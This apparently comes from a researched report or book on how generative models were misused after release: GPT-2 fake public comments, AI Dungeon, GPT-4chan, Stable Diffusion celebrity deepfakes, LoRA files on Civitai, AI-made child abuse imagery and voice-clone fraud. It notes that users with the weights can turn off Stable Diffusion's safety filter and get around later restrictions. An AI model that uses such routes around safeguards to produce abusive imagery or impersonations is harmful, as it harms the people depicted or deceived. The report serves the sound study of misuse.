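On 26 October 2019, about ten days before OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model, a program on an old HP laptop began submitting comments that GPT-2 had written to a US government website. The government was consulting the public on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In just over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55 percent of the 1,810 the consultation received.

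The program belonged to Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), he had worked hard to collect good comments from real constituents, and wanted federal agencies to understand how easily someone could fake them. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, describes how he fine-tuned the model on comments from earlier Medicaid consultations. He tagged each fake comment, and when the consultation closed he withdrew them all and gave the agency a list.

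This was research, though on a live government consultation, and it also tested OpenAI's argument about the labour of checking. Weiss read 2,082 of the generated comments and rejected about half, which he described as relatively quick work. One person could therefore outnumber the public in a small consultation, but a campaign of millions of comments would have needed a large staff to read them or would have had to accept nonsensical ones.

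Weiss then asked 108 people, who had all passed a test with easier examples, to tell the bot's comments from the others. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Weiss had picked the most coherent bot comments by hand, so the result does not show how well people could recognize GPT-2's unselected output.

Fake comments could already be produced in bulk before GPT-2. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and more than 21 million of them showed signs of simple search-and-replace programs. When fakes were written with GPT-2, analysts could no longer spot them by looking for repeated phrasing.

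Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI had published in February as the safest. Fine-tuning it on a narrow subject made up for much of its weakness. The task mattered more than the model's size in this case, although staged release is based on the assumption that larger models are more dangerous.

A commercial campaign has since raised similar suspicions. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 messages against it through CiviClick, a firm that advertises AI-assisted advocacy. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the messages. The consultant who ran the campaign said it had helped constituents voice their concerns.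 It is unclear how the campaign used AI, so it is a weak example of model misuse, but it is the kind of client work Weiss had warned about.

### The players of AI Dungeon

In December 2019, a month after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, a Utah start-up called Latitude launched AI Dungeon, an adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. It attracted 100,000 players in its first month. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players quickly discovered the game could write fluent sexual text. The game's communities on Reddit and Discord added channels for adult content. In the early months, players also reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

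Latitude moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against sexual content and hate speech, but it exempted Latitude and promoted the game as an example of what the model could do. In April 2021, a new OpenAI monitoring system detected that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded action, and Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April, according to Utah Business. Players complained that the filter also blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

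The companies' accounts differ. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it learned of the stories in early 2021 and itself started the conversation with OpenAI. It also says many players weren't at fault, because both its fine-tuning data and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material. The game could therefore produce such scenes unprompted, and Latitude banned some players for text they had not written. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, partly supports this in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, recalling that the sexual fantasies sometimes came from the users and sometimes from the AI.

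A player who deliberately steers the game toward the abuse of a child is misusing the model, but it is a malfunction if the game introduces the subject by itself. Erotic fiction about adults is harder to call misuse, since Latitude permitted it and many players openly enjoyed it.

The best-known number from the case comes from a player who had found a security flaw. He downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April 2021, searched a sample of 188,000 for sexually explicit words, and found them in 31 percent, or about 58,000 stories. The figure shows how popular sexual content was, but it can't be used as a rate of misuse because it doesn't separate adults from children or players' words from the model's.

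Adler writes that, after months of debate, OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models. It later planned to allow erotica for verified adults but dropped that plan in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

Players were discussing sexual content from the game on Reddit in December 2019, and a Latitude founder acknowledged the problem there within days of the launch. Months later, in 2020, OpenAI reported no successful deployments. That report could still have been accurate, because OpenAI was monitoring forums about malware, fraud and misinformation. It had chosen where to look based on its threat model, so it was unlikely to find anyone outside that model.

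### What OpenAI found in its own logs

With GPT-3, OpenAI could look at requests directly. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), the company reported that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes than propaganda. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and others were more common than it had expected. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

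OpenAI also admitted that it had designed a safeguard for the wrong kind of misuser. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. When it let a few customers generate longer outputs, it found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. This is plausible for the misuse it had actually found, since adverts for fake cures are short and role-play proceeds a few lines at a time. OpenAI came to think that even for propaganda, short posts that draw attention to misleading material might be a greater danger than long articles.

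OpenAI's account is more credible because a company has little reason to publish a mistake of this kind, but it contains almost no numbers. OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds were spammers, role-players or propagandists, how many customers it had checked, or whether an "actor" was a person, a firm or a user account. The account also doesn't show that propagandists stayed away, because a spammer who sends thousands of similar adverts is easier to detect than a careful operator who asks for a few plausible posts a day. OpenAI's later reports do describe state-linked influence operations.

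Still, medical spam and racist role-play may have been so prominent because neither needs a reliable model. OpenAI had reasoned that misusers would wait for reliable models, because a propagandist who posts nonsense under a false name risks exposure. But a role-player who gets nonsense just tries again, and a spammer loses one message out of thousands. GPT-3 was already good enough for such users, and GPT-2 had been good enough for some of AI Dungeon's players.

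### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built the kind of unregulated extremist model that McGuffie and Newhouse had feared. He took GPT-J, an open-weight model that the volunteer research group EleutherAI had released a year earlier, and fine-tuned it on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and antisemitism. The posts came from 3.3 million discussion threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). He then let bots running on the model post to the same board as if they were people, and he released a video about it on 3 June, as The Gradient recounts.

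The bots and several variants made 15,000 posts in one day, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. An academic paper, *Automated Trolling*, puts the total at about 30,000 in a few days. Users of the board took several days to realize they were arguing with bots. One man could hardly have checked 15,000 posts a day, and he didn't need to, because incoherent or offensive posts attract little notice on /pol/.

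Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Fortune (2022) reported that people downloaded it more than 1,000 times before the site restricted access. The Stanford academics Percy Liang and Rob Reich led a public condemnation. Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete instance of harm the model had caused.

Kilcher had a point about the board itself, where the bots added more of what was already there. But his critics reasonably objected that he had deceived thousands of people without their consent and then given the tool to strangers. We don't know what those strangers did with it. GPT-4chan was a stunt by a lone individual who wanted an audience. His motive best fits the lowest of OpenAI's three tiers, while his skill best fits the middle one. Nothing suggests that he wanted to recruit anyone to an extremist cause.

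### From "no misuse seen" to "safe to release"

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reassuring only to the extent that the company was likely to notice misuse if it happened.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that amateurs are misusing the model, and forum monitoring would detect such misuse 60 percent of the time. If the monitoring finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29 percent. If the analyst also starts at 50 percent for a state group, whose misuse the same monitoring would detect only 5 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49 percent. The search therefore provides almost no evidence about the actor that OpenAI considered most capable.

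OpenAI also allowed little time for misuse to happen and become known. It released the August model's successor after about eleven weeks. Weiss made his comments in that period, but he withdrew them only after the consultation closed on 2 November, and OpenAI published its statement on 5 November. The AI Dungeon players came a month too late to be considered. Neither case would necessarily have stopped the release.

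OpenAI kept its claims within what this evidence could support. It acknowledged in the same statement that "we cannot be aware of all threats", and expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable. It also had reasons to publish besides the absence of visible misuse. It had the Cornell scores, and it wanted to help researchers learn to detect GPT-2's output. The decision to publish may well have been right, since the recorded misuse of GPT-2 was far milder than the disinformation campaigns OpenAI had feared.

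It also argued that determined actors could build such a model themselves. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. However, the replicators it named were research teams, and two of them, one at Hugging Face and the other at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had also adopted staged release. Nobody had published a full-size model when OpenAI wrote its August update, so withholding the full GPT-2 still kept it from people who could download a model but not train one.

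## 2022–2023: Stable Diffusion and the image forums

In August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, in stages over twelve days. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2 in stages. Somebody leaked Stable Diffusion during those twelve days, and by about 17 August, five days before the public release, users of the forum 4chan were making fake nudes of celebrities with it.

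### How the model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. During training, a program takes a captioned picture, adds random noise, and has a neural network estimate the noise. The noisy picture at step *t* is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The picture is slightly grainy at first and pure static by the end. The network receives x_t, the step number and the caption, and the program adjusts it to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true ε.

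To make a new picture, the program starts with static. The network estimates the noise, using the user's description as the caption, and the program removes some of it. These steps repeat, typically a few dozen times. If the description is "lighthouse", the static gradually becomes a lighthouse, because the network has trained on many noisy pictures with that caption. A diffusion model can invent the whole scene, whereas face swaps and DeepNude altered an existing picture.

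Doing this for every pixel takes a lot of computing power. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, proposed working on compressed pictures instead, using an autoencoder like the ones in the face-swap program. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, removes the noise from the compressed version, and expands the result. This made the model small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card.

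### A filter in a separate program

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter as a separate check that blacks out finished pictures it classes as sexual. The filter does not change what the network can generate. When a developer hosts the model, it also runs the filter, so users receive only the pictures that pass. People who have the weights can turn the filter off.

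Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says users can "readily" adjust the filter's settings, and invites suggestions for improving the filter. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that, unlike OpenAI with its hosted image model DALL-E, Stability AI "released the whole thing" (Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

The model also came with a licence that made users responsible for using it ethically and legally. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the licence lacked enforcement power because it relied on users to regulate themselves. This may go too far, since a licensor can in principle sue someone who breaks the terms. But it first has to identify that person, and people post on 4chan anonymously.

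A developer can build a more durable restriction into the weights by filtering nudity out of the training images, because a model trained on few nude images draws nudity badly. Stability AI first did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### Twelve days in August

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, dated 10 August, offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. According to the technology news site ActuIA, about 1,000 researchers would receive them. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day through the company's chat server, so they did not need the weights.

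The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the misuse of the leaked model to 17 August. The entry relies on a single press article published after the public release, so the exact day is uncertain. The order of events is better supported, because ActuIA also places the leak and the 4chan images before the public release, and Casper, Christoffersen and Yew put the leak a few days before 22 August in a critical essay that autumn. But all three accounts may draw on the same early reporting.

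Rando and colleagues found that Stability AI added the safety filter only three days before the public release. If the date of 17 August is right, the first known misusers had a copy that never included the filter.

Misuse therefore began five days before the public release and seven days after the release to researchers. The seven-day figure is more useful to a developer considering a limited release of weights. If each of 1,000 recipients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on a file, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The published accounts do not identify the leaker, and that person may have had no interest in celebrity nudes.

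On this evidence, an online community misused Stable Diffusion first. 4chan already had many members when the model arrived, whereas the face-swap forum had formed around one programmer's invention. Reddit users also quickly formed groups for AI-generated pornography. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* records, in an entry dated 24 August, that Reddit banned several of these groups. Reddit had earlier taken about three months to close r/deepfakes.

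### Who Stability AI had in mind

In its announcements, Stability AI wrote mostly about artists, researchers, and the "billions of people" who would soon make art. On misuse, it wrote, "We hope everyone will use this in an ethical, moral, and legal manner." It published no threat model with this statement. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no public report that the company had tested whether the model could make sexual images of real people.

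The company knew that some users behaved badly. In an interview with The Verge, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Anyone can use this AI art generator*, its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said people had created "amazingly hateful things" with the model. Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) called the company's approach mostly "anything goes".

Outsiders made more specific predictions. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published on 18 August, repeated TechCrunch's warnings that "bad actors" would train the model on inappropriate material and that people would make fake images of public figures, which people had probably already done the day before.

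OpenAI had also planned for this kind of misuse. Before releasing DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it removed explicit images from the training data, and it blocked requests for pornography and for images of famous people. Its list of malicious uses for GPT-2 three years earlier had not mentioned sexual content, so its threat model had improved. Four months after the DALL-E 2 release, people were misusing another company's model, Stable Diffusion, in the ways OpenAI had expected.

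Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake nudes of particular people at scale, a striking contrast with Stable Diffusion, which had similar ability. However, only OpenAI could see failed attempts on DALL-E 2, and it didn't publish them. DALL-E 2 was also both hosted by OpenAI and trained on filtered data. The first Stable Diffusion lacked both safeguards, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

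### Version 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version. The company had removed explicit images from the training data and changed how the model processed text, which made celebrities harder to depict. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that Mostaque told users on Discord the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. Some users accused the company of censorship.

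The Associated Press also noted that the update followed reports of celebrity nudes. A company spokesperson told the AP that the licence prohibited misuse "for illegal or immoral purposes", and described a filter that blurred images when it detected nudity. Hadero (2023) reported in *A.I. race prompts fears of deepfake porn proliferating* that users could still get around the restrictions because the code was public.

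A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION, the index of web pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image models.

Cleaner training data can restrict only the people who switch to the new model. Version 1.5, which predates the clean-up, still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the end of 2024, though many were surely for harmless purposes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) used a commercial detector in *From Celebrities to Anyone* and estimated that models in the Stable Diffusion family still accounted for about 42 percent of the fake sexual images on a 4chan board in early 2026.

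### From free forum to subscription

The forums that Reddit banned included r/unstablediffusion. A group called Unstable Diffusion continued on Discord and went from a community to a business in about three months. By November 2022 it was raising money for its own pornographic image service.

The reason was partly the cost of computing. A hobbyist with a good graphics card pays for little more than the electricity to make each picture, while a service that makes pictures for thousands of people has to rent or buy the cards. As a result, free users of Unstable Diffusion get 12 fast images a day and then have to subscribe, according to the blog of the software company PromptLayer. The blog also mentions reports of celebrity deepfakes getting past the service's filters.

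Another image service, Mage.space, followed a similar path. According to *Fantasy.ai is how the enshittification of Stable Diffusion begins*, a blog post by Stable Diffusion community member dbzer0, it attracted people without graphics cards by being free and uncensored, then began to charge for adult images and show adverts.

Neither blog is a strong source, and neither gives the share of pictures that showed real people. That share matters for classifying the two businesses, because pornography of invented adults is not misuse in itself, and a service can sell it without harming anyone identifiable. DeepNude's only purpose was to undress people in photographs. Unstable Diffusion is better described as a commercial pornography service that some customers misused than as a business built on misuse.

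### Civitai and the small add-on file

In its first weeks, people used Stable Diffusion mainly to make fakes of celebrities. The model had trained on many captioned pictures of famous people, so it associated their names with their faces, but it had no such information about a user's neighbour. In September 2022 a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth changed this. Kamachee and colleagues report that it could teach a model to depict a new person from three to five photographs.

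LoRA made the results of such training easy to share. A neural network stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, they contain 16,000 numbers in total, or 1.6 percent as many. "Low-rank" refers to the small inner dimension, here 8, which limits how much the training can change the model. A single face or drawing style needs only a small change. The trainer can share B and A as a small file, which anyone who has the original model can add to it. A face-swap network worked for only one pair of faces, whereas one LoRA file can put the same person into any scene the user describes.

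Users exchanged these files on Civitai, a website for sharing image models that opened in November 2022. The first file tagged "Celebrity" appeared there the same month. A year later the site had millions of users, backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a system of paid requests, according to press reports cited in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

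### Counting the variants

The best count of these files comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which used Civitai's public records to find 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and four in five were LoRA files.

Hawkins and colleagues gathered 15,349 variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each variant's name and description and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person. Of these, 96 percent depicted women. Deeptrace's 96 percent is a separate figure, the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic.

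These numbers measure the tools for making deepfakes, and it is harder to tell how many people used the files for sexual images. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" files had the tag "sexy", and well under 1 percent had "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. But the site's rules did not clearly prohibit the models themselves. A person could upload a model of an actress with a sample picture of her fully clothed, and other users could generate any images they liked with it on their own computers.

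The often-repeated claim that a LoRA takes 20 pictures and 15 minutes to make also needs qualifying. The figure of 20 pictures comes from uploaders' descriptions and a guide on Civitai, but some of the most popular files used about 200. The 15 minutes come from a YouTube tutorial. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the files, so they couldn't assess how good a quickly made LoRA is.

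The 34,439 files came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts uploaded only one file, while one uploaded 975. Civitai users could tip one another in a site currency, and all the "Celebrity" files together earned tips worth about $1,500, or roughly four cents each. Some uploaders may have made money elsewhere, but most were probably hobbyists who wanted the pictures or the approval of other users. Civitai was a venture-backed company whose library depended largely on unpaid work.

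In the same data, the number of new "Celebrity" files jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44 percent of the new LoRA files for Flux on Civitai depicted real people. The community could make these files soon after the release because it already had a method, a website and a shared library.

Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of such models on 4chan in July and August, and suggests that some of the activity had moved there from Civitai. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but because the rise came two months after the removal, it could have had other causes.

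The targets also seem to have changed by then. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a 4chan request board over 41 days in early 2026, and classed 55.8 percent as showing non-celebrities. Their classifier was 88 percent accurate on a test set. If it mislabeled celebrities and non-celebrities at the same rate, the true share would be about 58 percent, so it is fairly certain that most of the fakes on this board showed non-celebrities. The increase over time is less certain, because Cui and colleagues compare their result with 4.7 percent in earlier studies, and one of the main sites in those studies, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities.

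### Offenders against children

The earliest dated reports of child sexual abuse images made with the new generation of AI models come from the first half of 2023. ActiveFence, which sells content moderation, recorded a 172 percent increase in the amount shared during the first quarter. It also found a poll of almost 3,000 members of a closed forum, in which 78 percent of respondents had used or planned to use generative AI for this purpose, according to Help Net Security's *Generative AI*. The poll was anonymous, and the 78 percent includes people who only planned to use it.

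Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, saw their first AI-generated examples in spring 2023. According to the Indian news site BOOM, the IWF reported seven web addresses in June that appeared to contain them.

The first public reports of these offenders appeared six to nine months after the celebrity nudes on 4chan, but the gap may be due more to late detection than to late misuse. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) states that the charity began to monitor AI in early 2023, so it found its first cases within months of starting to look. ActiveFence's percentage also implies that some images were already in circulation before the increase it measured. These offenders used closed forums and risked prison if identified, whereas any journalist can read 4chan. The evidence fits both a real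 delay of several months and misuse that began in August 2022.

By autumn 2023 their use of AI was no longer marginal. The World Childhood Foundation's *Internet Watch Foundation* page reports that the IWF found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a single month. IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 illegal under British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like real photographs, according to Munoz Aroca (2023).

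The IWF uses several units in its later counts, which makes the trend easy to misread. A report usually concerns a web address, which may hold one image or many.

| Period | Reports | Images and videos | Videos among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | not comparable | not given |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 8,029 | 3,443 |
| January–June 2026 | not given | 6,310 (images only) | not given |

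The 2023 figure comes from the IWF's table of 51 reports it acted on that year. It excludes nine reports in a separate legal category and the dark web study. The next two figures come from the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 total of images and videos follows from the 14 percent rise given in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

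In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The comparison is correct, but 2025 was a low year for still images. Subtracting the videos suggests that images fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025, while videos rose from 13 to more than 3,000 as open video models spread. Even so, 6,310 images in six months is well above the 2024 rate.

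American figures rose faster. Kamachee and colleagues cite an increase in reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The reports also cover undressing apps and text such as grooming guides, so the figures are not a count of images. Part of the increase may also come from companies starting to look for this material. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removed another five to ten models a month.

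Court records of this misuse appeared last. In May 2024, 21 months after Stable Diffusion's release, the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using the model to make obscene images of children. The case was one of the first federal prosecutions over images made entirely by AI. In early 2025, police in several countries arrested dozens of people connected to an online community with hundreds of members that shared AI-generated abuse images.

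## Voice cloning, 2019–2026: fraud, pranks and elections

Hobbyists and forum members were the first known misusers of face swaps and of Stable Diffusion. The earliest recorded misuse of a cloned voice was a theft in March 2019, when a caller who sounded like a German chief executive persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to send €220,000 to an account in Hungary. If a program produced that voice, criminals were misusing voice cloning almost four years before 4chan users misused ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service that opened to the public in January 2023.

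### From hours of recordings to three seconds

A forger can fake a voice by splicing old recordings into new sentences. This would probably require many hours of recordings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

Neural networks need much less speech from the target because they learn from other speakers how people generally pronounce words. The target's sample only has to show how that person's speech differs. In a common design, a developer trains a model on recordings and transcripts of many speakers. One part of the model, the encoder, turns a sample of the target's speech into a short list of numbers that describes the voice. A second part, the synthesiser, combines this list with new text to produce the fake.

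VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers described in January 2023, works more like GPT-2. It compresses each second of speech into 75 frames of eight codes, and a language model predicts the next codes. Given three seconds of a person's speech, or 1,800 codes, the model continues in the same voice, speaking the words of a written text. The researchers trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech.

Bateman (2020) reported in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* that some programs could already make a very crude copy of a voice from three seconds of audio. A leading commercial seller claimed it could make a convincing copy from five minutes and had shown passable results from one minute. The main improvement over the next few years was in the quality of copies made from short samples.

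| System | Speech needed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrebird (by 2019) | at least 1 minute | anyone, as a hosted service |
| VALL-E (January 2023) | 3 seconds | Microsoft only |
| ElevenLabs beta (January 2023) | a few minutes | anyone, as a hosted service |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine (March 2024) | 15 seconds | selected partners, as a hosted service |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice (August 2025) | not stated | anyone, with open code and weights |

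Developers kept back the two systems that needed the least speech to clone a voice. The difference between three seconds and five minutes matters for someone whose only public recording is a voicemail greeting, but hardly matters for a film star with hours of interviews online.

### The false Johannes

The 2019 theft began late on a Friday afternoon. Posing as his boss, the caller told the British director that a Hungarian supplier needed the money urgently, and sent the payment details by email. The director found the request "rather strange", but he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid. When the thieves later asked for a second payment, he was suspicious and rang his boss. The fake boss called again while the two were talking. *An AI first*, a Washington Post report that ran in the Daily Herald, gives this account and quotes the director's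 email about "the false Johannes".

The theft is well supported, because the insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole loss. The evidence that the voice was synthetic is much weaker. Nobody recorded the call, and the police investigation ended without a suspect. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, believed the thieves had used commercial software. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. His test shows that cloning a voice was possible in 2019, but not that the thieves did it.

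The director's impression doesn't settle the matter either, since a talented mimic would have left him with the same one. Bateman points out that skilled impersonators can copy a voice without AI and cover their mistakes by creating urgency, and this caller wanted the money within an hour. A clone would probably have caused awkward pauses in the conversation because, as Bateman described the technology a year later, the caller typed and the program spoke. But Symantec, a security firm, had seen thieves explain away such glitches by claiming to be in a lift or a car, so that doesn't rule out a clone. On this evidence, a clone and a mimic are about equally believable.

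In 2019 Ajder and colleagues wrote that nobody had produced concrete evidence of synthetic audio in this case or in similar ones. Later retellings omitted this doubt. ICAEW (2025), a British accountancy body, described an AI voice clone as a fact, and its account replaced the late payment to a supplier with the closing of an acquisition.

Symantec said it had found at least three cases in which thieves mimicked an executive's voice to cheat a company, one with losses in the millions of dollars. It would not name the companies or say whether the British firm was among them. SiliconANGLE (2019) quotes a BBC description of the audio as "seemingly deepfaked", and the evidence does not support a much firmer claim.

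Criminals had the means to fake a voice. Ajder and colleagues found freelancers who offered custom voice cloning at $10 for 50 words, so a 500-word script would have cost $100. But a finished recording can't answer questions, so it suits a voicemail better than a conversation. Vice described a fake voicemail from a chief executive, which the security firm Nisos analysed. The words sounded chopped up and pasted together, and there was no background noise. The Nisos researchers thought that the criminals were testing whether the target would call back. This is better evidence of a fake than anything from the British case, because a voicemail leaves a recording.

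### Six days at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs opened its beta on 23 January 2023, the day it announced $2 million in funding, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Users could upload a few minutes of anyone's speech and type what the voice should say. The company said it had developed the technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games.

The following Sunday, 29 January, 4chan users uploaded clips of cloned celebrity voices, and Vice reported on them the next day. In one, a clone of the actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Gizmodo described another in which a cartoon character talked about beating his wife, an allusion to allegations against the actor who had voiced him. Fortune (2023) mentions a fake Bill Gates blaming a Covid vaccine for AIDS. Many of the clips were racist or transphobic, and some were harmless.

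The first public artefact therefore appeared six days after release, and the first attempts probably came sooner. Vice wrote only that 4chan members appeared to have used ElevenLabs, but the evidence that they did is fairly strong. According to the International Business Times, a 4chan post that shared a wide range of the clips also linked to the beta. In a 30 January tweet reproduced by Gizmodo Australia (2023), ElevenLabs acknowledged an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" after what it called a "crazy weekend". It did not mention 4chan or any particular clip.

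In the same thread, the company asked Twitter users for advice and offered three ideas. It could require payment details or full identification, ask users to read a set text in the voice they wanted to clone, or scrap the tool and approve each request by hand. The first idea is aimed at people who want to stay anonymous, such as the posters on 4chan. The second would also obstruct a thief with a stolen credit card, because he can't make his target read the text. ElevenLabs had announced extra safeguards by 1 February, according to an update to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023), and it restricted cloning to paying customers.

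Hosting the model did not delay its misuse. 4chan users obtained Stable Diffusion through a leak about a week after its release to researchers, but they could use ElevenLabs without one. Hosting did let the company change the terms for all users at once, nine days after launch.

As with image models, an online community was the first to misuse ElevenLabs. The 2019 theft can't count as the first misuse of any particular model, because nobody identified the software. It could still show that criminals were the first to misuse voice cloning in general, but only if the voice was synthetic.

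Who could hear the fakes may also explain the difference between the two cases. Bateman separates "broadcast" fakes, which spread through public channels, from "narrowcast" fakes, which go to one person through a private channel such as a phone call. The prank clips were broadcast fakes that 4chan users wanted people to hear. The victim of a fraud call, a narrowcast fake, may never learn that a program was speaking, so thieves could have used the ElevenLabs beta in its first week without leaving any public trace. In May 2023 the security firm Recorded Future (2023) reported that "threat actors", a term that covers criminals and other attackers, were already abusing voice cloning.

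### A consultant and a magician

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's urged them not to vote. The calls also displayed a false number, according to the FCC (2024), the US communications regulator. GZERO Media reports that the maker had used ElevenLabs. The company banned the account within a week (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*). In February, ElevenLabs tightened its rules on impersonating public figures.

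Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had ordered the calls. He was then working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Connecticut Public (2024), citing NBC News, reported that Kramer had hired Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana, to make the audio. Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost about a dollar, and that he received $150. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme.

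The legal costs were far higher. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, faced a $2 million fine and settled for $1 million, according to WBUR (2024). The FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million, its first fine involving generative AI according to Fortune (2024), and confirmed the penalty in September 2024. The fine was based on the Truth in Caller ID Act, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2024). Kramer violated that act by using a false number, so he would have broken the same law if he had hired a human impressionist.

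New Hampshire also brought more than two dozen criminal charges against Kramer, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. Despite the acquittal, there is little doubt that Kramer arranged the calls, because he had admitted it.

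Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about the technology. Max Weiss had given a similar reason for submitting comments written by GPT-2 to a Medicaid consultation, but Weiss tagged his fakes and withdrew them when the consultation closed. Kramer's explanation may be sincere, but his conduct doesn't support it, because he admitted his part only about a month after the primary, when voters could no longer act on it.

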